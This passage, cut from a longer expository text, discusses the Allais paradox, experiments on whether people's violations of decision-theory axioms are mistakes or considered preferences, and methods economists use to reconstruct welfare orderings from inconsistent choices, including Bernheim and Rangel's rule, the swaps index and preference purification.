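Many people choose gamble 1, which makes them rich for certain, over gamble 2. They also choose gamble 4 over gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning seems hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

No expected-utility function fits this pair of choices. Let n, s and b be the utilities of nothing, the smaller prize and the bigger prize. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

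s > 0.01n + 0.10b + 0.89s, and so 0.11s > 0.01n + 0.10b.

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that

0.90n + 0.10b > 0.11s + 0.89n, and so 0.01n + 0.10b > 0.11s.

These results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so even extreme caution about money can't explain the choices. The choices violate the *independence axiom*: if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of the same third thing. Here the third thing is whatever tickets 12–100 pay, which is the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so it shouldn't affect either choice.

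The choices are not circular, however, because a person could rank the gambles 1, 2, 4, 3 from best to worst without contradiction. An analyst could work with that ranking, but not by using Savage's formula.

### Savage changes his answer

Allais put a problem of this kind to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage gave the usual answers, choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3, which broke an axiom of his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he laid out the gambles by ticket number and noticed that in each problem his choice made no difference if the ticket was above 11. For tickets 1 to 11, gamble 1 matched gamble 3 and gamble 2 matched gamble 4, so in both problems he was deciding whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the $500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote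 that he had "corrected an error".

Allais saw no error to correct. The prizes on tickets 12–100 make gamble 1 a certainty, and he thought a prudent person could reasonably value certainty for its own sake. Someone who takes gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has thrown away a guaranteed fortune, which was never on offer to someone choosing between gambles 3 and 4.

Describing the outcomes more fully can reconcile Allais's preferences with expected utility. If ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain fortune, its utility in gamble 2 is n − r, where r measures the regret. The first inequality becomes

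0.11s > 0.01(n − r) + 0.10b,

which is compatible with the second if r is large enough. But Broome's rule allows this only if it is rational to care about the regret, and that is close to what Savage and Allais disagreed about.

Savage's side also has a practical argument. Suppose you plan to take gamble 4, but before you commit, someone draws the ticket and tells you only that its number is 11 or lower. Gamble 3 now guarantees $500,000, and many people would switch to it. Like Maya with her treats, they would abandon their plan, even though they knew when they made it that they might hear this news. A defender of Allais can reply that a resolute person would keep to the plan.

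The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa suggested in *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010) that we settle such disputes separately for each person. If someone wants to change their choices after seeing which axiom they break, the choices were irrational by their own standards. Otherwise, the axiom is the wrong standard for them.

### Arguments for both sides

Slovic and Tversky had already tried something similar in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary money, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response.

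Researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version in 2024, with 147 people and real money. Sixty people violated the axiom before reading an argument, and 61 did afterwards.

Many people had changed their minds, but in opposite directions. Of the 60 who began by violating the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who began by obeying it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers. But half of the people it persuaded had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, taking the risk in the first problem and playing safe in the second, and that pattern has no well-known defence. Violations were split fairly evenly between the two patterns at the start, but by the end 50 of the 61 followed Allais's.

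An analyst who shows a person only one of these arguments therefore has a fair chance of getting the answer it supports. It would be better to show both and see whether the person's answer lasts. The results also suggest that people can tell when a violation has a reason behind it.

### Letting people judge their own inconsistencies

An experimenter can instead show people their conflicting answers without arguing for either. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students who made imaginary choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in several formats. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance of entering a second fifty-fifty gamble, while another showed the resulting 25% chances directly. If a student's answers differed, the experimenters displayed both screens and asked whether it made sense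 to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to.

Of these students, 237 repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later. Their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end, and their cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The experimenters also invited students to revise answers that already agreed. The students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they were not just changing whatever they were shown. The fall in cycles is weaker evidence, because ranking the options removes a cycle whatever the student thinks of transitivity.

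One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes chose differently when the screen also showed how their earlier investments might have turned out but hadn't. Expected utility theory treats these lost possibilities as irrelevant, but the students may have thought, like Allais, that what a person could have had matters.

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want if they deliberated fully and made no errors, and cite Railton's idealised person in support. They estimate that reconsideration reduced the variance of random error in the students' choices by 70%. They found no sign that it made students systematically more or less cautious, although that estimate is imprecise. These results are encouraging for extrapolation because they suggest that removing errors can make a person's attitude to risk clearer without replacing it.

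### Asking which rules people want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before testing their choices. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, simple diagrams of six rules and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose between lotteries for them or would rather choose themselves. About 85% wanted each rule. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, the experimenters also included each rule's opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 11% wanted these.

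The participants then chose between lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. They broke rules they wanted in 30% of cases and rules they did not want in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people had broken a rule they wanted, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

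These averages hide large differences between the rules. The last column shows how often people who had wanted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit it.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit rule | Dropped rule | Changed choices to fit opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 43% |
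| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 44% |

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires someone who chooses A from A, B and C to also choose A when C is unavailable. *Consistency* here means giving the same answer to the same question. *Dominance* forbids choosing a stochastically dominated lottery, one with worse chances than another on offer. *Branch independence* requires that a person's preference between two lotteries stay the same when an outcome they share is replaced with the same new outcome in both. The usual Allais choices violate this part of independence, because people's preference switches when the shared outcome of tickets 12–100 changes from $500,000 to nothing.

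Some figures for the opposite rules come from very few cases, seven for consistency and eight for branch independence. Still, the comparison matters because people may adjust their choices to fit any rule an experimenter shows them. For irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, participants clearly distinguished the rule from its opposite. For independence, the difference was small, and it disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people online. That group changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, both for independence and for its opposite.

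Dominance was the most popular rule, chosen by 90% of participants, yet people left almost half of their violations of it unresolved. They more likely failed to see how the rule applied, or were tired of revising their answers, since it is hard to believe that they wanted a worse lottery.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this design and concluded that most clear violations were intentional. They tested 237 people at the University of Bonn on four rules: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 948 combinations of person and rule, 240 clearly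 fit one category, and about 70% of those were intentional.

The experimenters had picked lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the rules. In one pair, a random draw decided which column would determine the payment:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but X offers a 42% chance of €9 and Y only 38%, so X dominates Y. But someone who chooses X may get nothing and see that Y would have paid €30. A person who wanted to avoid that regret could knowingly choose Y.

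About half of the participants violated dominance at least once. When the experimenters showed 112 other people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, none of them did. The lists made the better lottery easy to spot, but they also hid which prizes went together, which removed the reason for regret.

The biggest known cause of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is which participants each experiment counted. In the Ohio experiment, only people who had asked for a rule could revise their violations of it. The Bonn experiment also included people who had never wanted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out, the intentional share of clear violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. It fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. For transitivity and consistency, intentional violations and mistakes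 became about equally common.

Changing the display made little difference to the intentional share for the three rules that people still violated. The Bonn researchers also let people review all their choices about a rule together and left out the perverse rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. They did not test these changes separately.

The 70% figure probably overstates how many violations people had thought through. Someone who declined a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, while someone counts as a mistaken violator only after changing at least one choice. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person's answer about the rule never changed. Some of these people may have rejected the principle, but others may only have wanted to make their own choices.

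The results for consistency add to this doubt. With the plain lists, people violated consistency by answering two identical questions differently, yet 71% of the clear violations counted as intentional. Regret can't explain that, because the options were the same both times. Indifference could, since someone who doesn't mind which lottery they get has no reason to correct either answer.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard axioms. But they found evidence that people treated violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, and none for the other four rules. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. A person who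 leaves such a violation in place may therefore have failed to understand it rather than endorsed it.

### When a violation may be random

Some apparent violations may be neither reasoning mistakes nor considered preferences. In the *common-ratio effect*, a close relative of the Allais problem, people choose differently after an experimenter reduces all the chances of winning by the same proportion. For example, someone might prefer $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set at zero,

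u(23) > 0.8u(30) implies 0.2u(23) > 0.16u(30),

so the person should not switch.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that people chose the safer option 74% of the time in pairs of the first kind, and about 15 percentage points less often in pairs with the reduced chances. But random error can also produce such a gap. Reducing the chances to a fifth reduces the difference in expected utility to a fifth, so errors of the same size push choices closer to fifty-fifty.

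A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer option and makes random errors of the kind economists usually assume. If they choose it 74% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. A fifth of that, 0.21, corresponds to choosing it 55% of the time. Random error alone could therefore produce a 19-point drop without any change in underlying preferences.

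Christina McGranaghan and colleagues made this objection in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects* (2024). To avoid the problem, they asked 900 people to value the options instead of only choosing between them, and did not find the systematic preference that the usual choices suggest. Some individuals may still have that preference, but a person who switches back and forth when asked again may have no violation to explain.

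### Are strange attitudes to risk just a response to complexity?

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argues that many well-known oddities in choices about risk are mistakes. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and the rest held nothing. As a lottery, this set paid the contents of one random box. As a "mirror" of the lottery, it paid the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. The mirror involved no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 was a mistake.

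With lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses. *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, describes this pattern, and economists often use it to explain the Allais choices too. In Oprea's main experiment, with 184 people, the pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who misjudged one also tended to misjudge the other (correlation 0.68). Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and that analysts should not respect it when judging people's welfare. If he is right, an analyst could remove much of a person's apparent attitude to risk without removing anything they care about.

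Uri Simonsohn objected on Data Colada that the experiment had confused its participants. Three-quarters made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

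Confusion can produce the same pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average. That is far more than the average payout of a 10% chance of $25 ($2.50) and far less than that of a 90% chance ($22.50).

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that even people who made no errors misvalued mirrors on average, and that the median summarises their answers poorly. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he adds that he had not rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour. He disputes whether that behaviour shows what people want.

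Bernheim and colleagues tested the mirror method with simpler choices. At first, the common-ratio effect was almost as large in riskless tasks (14 percentage points) as in risky ones (17 percentage points). In another version, people first filled in a table showing what each ticket paid and how likely it was. Their errors in riskless tasks fell from 24% to 11%, and the common-ratio effect in those tasks became much weaker, while the effect with real risk stayed about as strong. Many people had apparently mistaken the riskless tasks for lotteries. If so, they made similar choices because they saw both tasks as risky, and the similarity doesn't show that their choices about real risk were mistakes.

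### Calling something a mistake without using an axiom

A person can obey every axiom and still make a mistake, as Fred does when he asks for box A. Bernheim and colleagues therefore define an *improvable* choice without reference to consistency. A choice is improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would have chosen differently.

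The researchers distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. The person may misunderstand the options or their consequences. They may understand everything but fail to pick the option that best serves their aims, perhaps because they took a shortcut. Or they may have the wrong aims. The researchers doubt that evidence could prove that someone's aims are wrong. Someone who drinks a lot of sugary drinks may have false beliefs about diabetes, which we can correct. But if she knows all the health risks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no other fact will show that she is wrong. The same applies to someone who understands both Savage's and Allais's arguments and sides with Allais.

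Misunderstanding is the easiest of these failures to test for. In the risky tasks, people filled in 11% of the tables incorrectly. The common-ratio effect was larger among choices with correct tables (15 percentage points) than among those with errors (8 points), so misreading the lotteries did not cause it. But in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was certain, the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices.

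An analyst who treats low confidence as a sign of a mistake needs to ask what the person is unsure about, because someone can be unsure of winning a bet and still be sure that they want to make it. The common-ratio effect reversed when people reported confidence below 50 out of 100, so if low confidence marked a mistake, the absence of the effect would be the mistake. But when the researchers asked people to explain their doubts about risky choices, the most common top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. Only 22% of these choices had a top-rated reason that implied the person might have decided poorly.

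### Which inconsistencies to correct

The case for calling an inconsistency a mistake is strongest when it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change which of the existing options a person prefers. People who saw that they had broken this rule usually corrected their choices and rarely gave up the rule. They were also much less willing to follow the opposite rule than this one. Unless the person explains why the extra option mattered, an analyst can usually remove the inconsistency, although the person still has to say which choice was wrong.

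Most cycles also look like mistakes, but an analyst should ask the person before removing one. Regret can make someone's preferences cyclic when different lotteries give the best outcome in different circumstances, and the Bonn experiment used lotteries of this kind. If the person has such a reason and still endorses the cycle after seeing it, extrapolation has to preserve it.

Choosing a dominated option is usually a mistake when the person cares only about the money. The low rate of correction in Ohio is weak evidence against this, because many people wanted the rule and left their violations unresolved. If the person cares about regret, the amounts of money don't fully describe the outcomes, and the option may not be dominated.

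If someone's answers to the same question keep changing, an analyst can treat the options as roughly equal. If their answers differ between two descriptions of the same lottery, the analyst needs to be more careful, because the new description may have revealed something the person cares about. If the person says it didn't, the difference was a mistake.

The evidence does not justify correcting people who violate independence, including branch independence. Some people agree with Savage once they understand the axiom, others agree with Allais, and many don't seem to understand how the axiom applies. An analyst should explain both arguments, check that the person can apply them to a new example, and ask again later. If the person still sides with Allais, the analyst should keep the preference and use a model that allows for it.

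Like the budget experiments, these experiments did not test completeness, which Benjamin and colleagues assumed. So someone who has corrected every mistake they recognise may still have no ranking between, say, a career and a family.

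## Reconstructing an ordering from inconsistent choices

Even after a person has corrected every mistake they recognise, some of their choices may still conflict. Someone who has to act for them then needs a way to turn those choices into a ranking. Welfare economists have developed three main methods. The first ranks two options only if the person's choices never conflict over them. The second finds the complete ordering that best fits the choices. The third, preference purification, tries to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning.

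### Ranking only what the choices agree on

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose an analyst asks a worker which snack she would like next week, and her answer depends on when the analyst asks, as in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment.

| Snacks on offer | Choice after lunch | Choice in the late afternoon |
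|---|---|---|
| Apple (a) or chocolate bar (b) | a | b |
| Apple (a) or rice cake (c) | a | a |
| Chocolate bar (b) or rice cake (c) | b | b |
| All three | a | b |

She never takes the rice cake when she could have one of the others, so the apple and the chocolate bar both rank above it. Her choices between the apple and the chocolate bar conflict, so the rule leaves those two unranked. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, adding a penny to the apple would make it the better option. Even with the penny, she would probably still choose the chocolate in the late afternoon, so the pair would stay unranked.

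The rule requires the analyst to treat "an apple chosen after lunch" and "an apple chosen in the late afternoon" as the same option. If every detail of a choice counted as part of the option, each option would appear in only one choice, and the analyst could learn nothing about one choice from another. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a detail would change if someone else made the decision. A car is the same colour whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. How hungry the worker will be when she eats is also part of the option, but the time when she makes the choice is not, because that detail disappears when someone else chooses for her. This test suits value extrapolation, where someone else always works out what to do on the person's behalf.

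If the analyst knows what the person would choose from every possible menu, the rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. From a menu of all three, the person could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But they must choose something, so the three rankings can't all hold.

An analyst who knows only how a person chooses between pairs will infer a cyclic ranking if the person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. Asking what she would choose from all three breaks the cycle. If she says a, then a still ranks above b, and b above c, but a and c become unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. The new ranking has no cycles, but it isn't transitive.

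The rule also never overrules the person, because anything she chose from a menu counts as one of the best options on it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked. Sometimes an option she did not choose counts as well. In an example they base loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule allows either to be best for him in the second case, buying nothing because that is what he did, and strawberry because he prefers it to each alternative when the choice is less overwhelming.

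This caution has a high price. One contrary choice in a thousand removes a ranking just as surely as five hundred would, and further evidence can only remove more. If the person chooses consistently within each context, the rule amounts to requiring unanimity, so that x ranks above y only if

u_d(x) > u_d(y) in every context d,

where u_d is the utility function that fits the person's choices in context d. The woman with three moods has no two options that she ranks the same way in every mood, so the rule tells us nothing about what she wants. For someone whose price for a bottle of wine moves between $10 and $30 with an irrelevant number, the rule ranks the bottle above $9 and below $31, and is silent about everything in between.

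Bernheim and Rangel accept that, across every conceivable choice situation, a person's choices might conflict so much that they would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore let the analyst discard some choices, such as those made when someone was confusing or manipulating the person. The resulting ordering then depends heavily on which choices the analyst discards. One analyst might discard Maya's choice on day 30 because temptation distorted it, while another might discard her earlier choices because she could not properly appreciate the treat from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone cannot settle this disagreement, and their framework allows the analyst to keep all of these choices and accept a gap in the ordering.

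The rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that a person makes every time. If Fred always asks for box A because of a false belief, the rule ranks A above B. The analyst would need to know about that belief to discard those choices.

### The ordering that contradicts the fewest choices

An analyst who wants a complete ranking can look for the ordering closest to what the person actually chose. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, measure closeness with a *swaps index*. For each choice, they count the available options that the ordering ranks above the chosen one, and then add up these counts:

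swaps = Σ (number of available options ranked above the chosen one).

For each choice, the index counts how many of the available options an ordering ranks above the chosen one. If every choice is between two options, this count is 1 when the ordering contradicts the choice and 0 when it doesn't, so the best ordering is the one that contradicts the fewest choices. If a diner chooses the dish ranked fifth out of five, that adds four swaps, while choosing the second-ranked dish adds one. An older method, which looks for the largest consistent subset of the choices, would count either as one contradiction.

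Suppose a person chooses ten times between each pair of three options. They choose a over b 7 times, b over c 8 times, and c over a 6 times. The majorities form a cycle, so any ordering will contradict some of the 30 choices.

| Ordering, best to worst | Contradictions: a and b | b and c | a and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| b, c, a | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| b, a, c | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
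| c, a, b | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| a, c, b | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |

Option a ranks first in the best ordering and last in the runner-up. If the person had chosen c over a once more, the two orderings would tie at 12 contradictions each, and with two more such choices the runner-up would become the best ordering. An analyst who gave the person option a on this evidence might be giving them the option they least prefer.

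A simple model of error shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose the person has a single ordering and slips on each choice with the same probability e, independently of the others. An ordering with k contradictions then gives the 30 choices a probability of

eᵏ (1 − e)³⁰⁻ᵏ.

If the error rate e is below ½, an ordering that contradicts fewer of the choices always makes those choices more probable, which is a good reason to use the method when mistakes are random. But the winning ordering makes these choices only ((1 − e)/e)² times as probable as the runner-up does. With an error rate of 11 in 30, that is (19/11)², or about three times.

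The person may also have no single ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues' test gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.1, just above the limit of 1 for someone who switches between transitive rankings. With only ten choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess, so the data might have come from someone whose ranking changes with their mood.

The result can depend on an option that should be irrelevant. The person chose c over a six times in ten, but the best ordering puts a above c because the person usually chose a over b and b over c. An analyst following the method would choose a from all three options, but would choose c if b became unavailable and the method were applied to a and c alone. This switch breaks the rule of irrelevant alternatives, which people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment usually wanted their own choices to obey.

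Still, the method has strengths. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it accounts for how often a person chose each option, so an occasional slip does little damage. It also measures how badly even the best ordering fits. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that it recovers a person's true preferences under many models of imperfect choice. Lu and Netzer extended this result to choices from budgets, but found that it requires, roughly, that the person choose better options more often than worse ones, a condition that some models violate.

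Systematic influences can break that condition, and the result may then depend on when the analyst asks. If the worker chose between the apple and the chocolate bar 15 times after lunch and 5 times in the late afternoon, the method would rank the apple first. If the numbers were reversed, it would rank the chocolate first, although nothing about her had changed. The method therefore handles random slips better than conflicts between contexts.

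An analyst can reduce the risk by examining the orderings that fit almost as well as the best one. In the example, the two best orderings both put b above c, so that ranking is fairly safe to act on, but the position of a is not.

### Removing errors by formula

Preference purification treats some choices differently from others. Sunstein and Thaler want to know what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues criticise the approach in general but accept it for energy tariffs. When suppliers sell identical energy at different prices and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the details are complicated, we can safely call that a mistake. We can rank the tariffs by price without relying on the customer's judgement, but no such independent ranking exists for cake and fruit.

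Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed one of the most detailed methods. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The answers don't fit expected utility, which the three economists regard as the right standard for decisions under risk. They propose that the doctor describe the answers with prospect theory, remove the parts of the model that represent bias, and use what remains to choose the treatment.

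The Allais gambles show what such a correction can do. Prospect theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Suppose the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 1.3. Suppose also that the person gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, an 11% chance 0.20 and a 99% chance 0.91. With these utilities, the value of a gamble is

w(chance of at least $500,000) × 1 + w(chance of $2,500,000) × 0.3.

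The correction replaces the weights with the actual probabilities.

| Gamble | Value with the person's weights | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $500,000 for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2: mostly $500,000, with a small risk of nothing | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 3: 11% chance of $500,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With their own weights, the person prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which is Allais's pattern. After the correction, they prefer gambles 2 and 4. Savage began with the same pattern but removed the inconsistency by settling on gambles 1 and 3. Both results satisfy the independence axiom, but under the formula this person gives up a guaranteed fortune that Savage would have kept.

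Infante and colleagues doubt that the formula corrects an error of reasoning. The person chooses as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but the experimenter has told them what the probabilities are. Someone who had just heard that an outcome had a 1% chance would say 1% if asked how likely it was. The weights summarise the person's choices and needn't correspond to any step in their thinking.

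Bleichrodt and his co-authors also give a more modest defence. They acknowledge that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, but argue that a doctor sometimes has to decide using poor data. Infante and colleagues find this more acceptable, and call it *regularisation*. An economist mapping unemployment might assign one home to a person who has two, because the model allows only one. That is a reasonable simplification as long as nobody concludes that the person lives in only one place. Similarly, the ordering with the fewest contradictions lets the doctor act consistently, but does not show that the patient had that ordering in mind.

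### Joe and the perfect reasoner

Infante and colleagues' main objection to preference purification is that it treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor memory and weak self-control. Purifying the person's preferences means recovering those of the inner agent. Economists who use the method don't believe people literally contain such an agent, but they assume that error-free reasoning would produce consistent preferences and don't explain how it would.

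Infante and colleagues question whether the inner agent can be identified with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking, and may help with hard problems without being able to rank every option by itself. They also cite Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do.

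Their best argument is the example of Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. A hypothetical SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how to weigh health against pleasure, and nothing in decision theory or behavioural economics guarantees that a calculation could settle this.

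Suppose nothing does settle it. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever food is in front, as Joe does. If he takes it, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning, because he has no reason to prefer the other. His choices therefore depend on the display even though he makes no errors. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking. We would have no way to discover which one he would make up, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

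The example shows that removing errors doesn't always settle what someone prefers, so an analyst can't infer a mistake just from seeing an irrelevant feature change someone's choice. In other cases, there may be a clear answer. SuperReasoner would pick the cheapest energy tariff wherever it appeared on the page, and if Joe wrongly thought the cake was sugar-free, correcting him might settle the matter. A London School of Economics blog post argues that desires for things like health and tastiness are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways of trading them off. It concludes that we should presume each of the conflicting choices is acceptable unless we have specific grounds for suspecting a mistake, such as a false belief.

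Sugden himself proposes giving people opportunities to choose, rather than trying to satisfy their preferences. Thoma (2020) argues that Sugden's critique is not enough to justify such a radical step.

### Hausman's reply and Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but thinks purification doesn't need them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets. We can conclude that he would prefer fruit if he were reasoning well, without assuming that some part of him has already worked this out.

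Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also thinks life's small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but believes there is a place for spontaneity too. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. He might also have regretted the fruit if he had chosen it only because he had brought too little money for the cake. Asking Joe which version of him is his true self doesn't help if his answer changes between the cafeteria counter and the mirror.

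Hausman also suggests measuring people's preferences under conditions that introduce no bias. Infante and colleagues point out that people may choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Neither way of asking is obviously biased, so an experimenter looking for unbiased conditions would still have to decide which answer to believe.

The two sides partly describe different people. Hausman's Joe regrets the cake, and nothing in Hausman's description suggests that he would defend it at another time, whereas the Joe in the reply would defend both choices. An analyst can find out which Joe a real person resembles by asking him about the cake in both places, including when he is hungry and the cake is in front of him. If he says even then that he wishes he would take the fruit, the case for fruit is strong. If his judgement changes with his surroundings, his regret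 at the mirror is only one of his conflicting judgements.

*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* offers a way to decide in favour of fruit in some cases. If Joe has a stable commitment to healthy eating that he endorses and feels, his preferences are those that fit a plan based on that commitment. The proposal doesn't cover every choice, and it can't settle the question if Joe is equally committed to spontaneity.

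### The nearest consistent version of a person

The philosopher Lukas Beck has developed Hausman's position into a fuller account based on *structural rationality*, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together and not how the person arrived at them. For example, believing both a claim and its opposite is structurally irrational. For Beck, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if they were structurally rational but otherwise changed as little as possible. To find these preferences, an analyst asks what would have to change to make the person's attitudes consistent. The answer doesn't depend on any hidden process in the person's mind, so the account avoids the objection about an inner agent.

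Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to him. Structural rationality then requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he intends to have the cake, he can become consistent by intending to have the fruit instead.

But Joe would also become consistent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change and would lead him to choose cake. Beck replies that dropping this intention may create conflicts elsewhere in Joe's attitudes, but he allows that several consistent versions of a person can be equally close to the real one. To choose between them, he would use widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. He treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, so other evidence can break a tie.

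This is a sensible way for a doctor or a policymaker to decide. But someone who extrapolates Joe's values this way relies at the final step on what is good for people in general, because Joe's own attitudes support both answers. Closeness is also hard to measure, because an analyst has to judge how many attitudes a person has and whether giving up a lifelong value is a bigger change than giving up a passing desire. The same difficulty arose with the three options, where two orderings fitted the choices almost equally well but disagreed about whether option a was best or worst.

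Beck's account doesn't necessarily give SuperReasoner a ranking of cake and fruit either. If SuperReasoner has no such ranking, and structural rationality doesn't require one, he is already as consistent as he needs to be.

### Principles that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argue that these difficulties have a common source. They state the assumptions that economists use to get from choices to welfare, which they set out again in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026):

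- *Normative individualism*: x can be better for a person than y only if they would choose x over y in some context. If they would choose x in every context, x is better.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for the person doesn't vary with the context in which they choose.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them.

If a person's choices never vary with context, normative individualism implies the other two principles. The person always chooses an option they have chosen once, so that option is better for them in every context. Standard economics assumes such choices, so economists who use it never have to decide between the principles.

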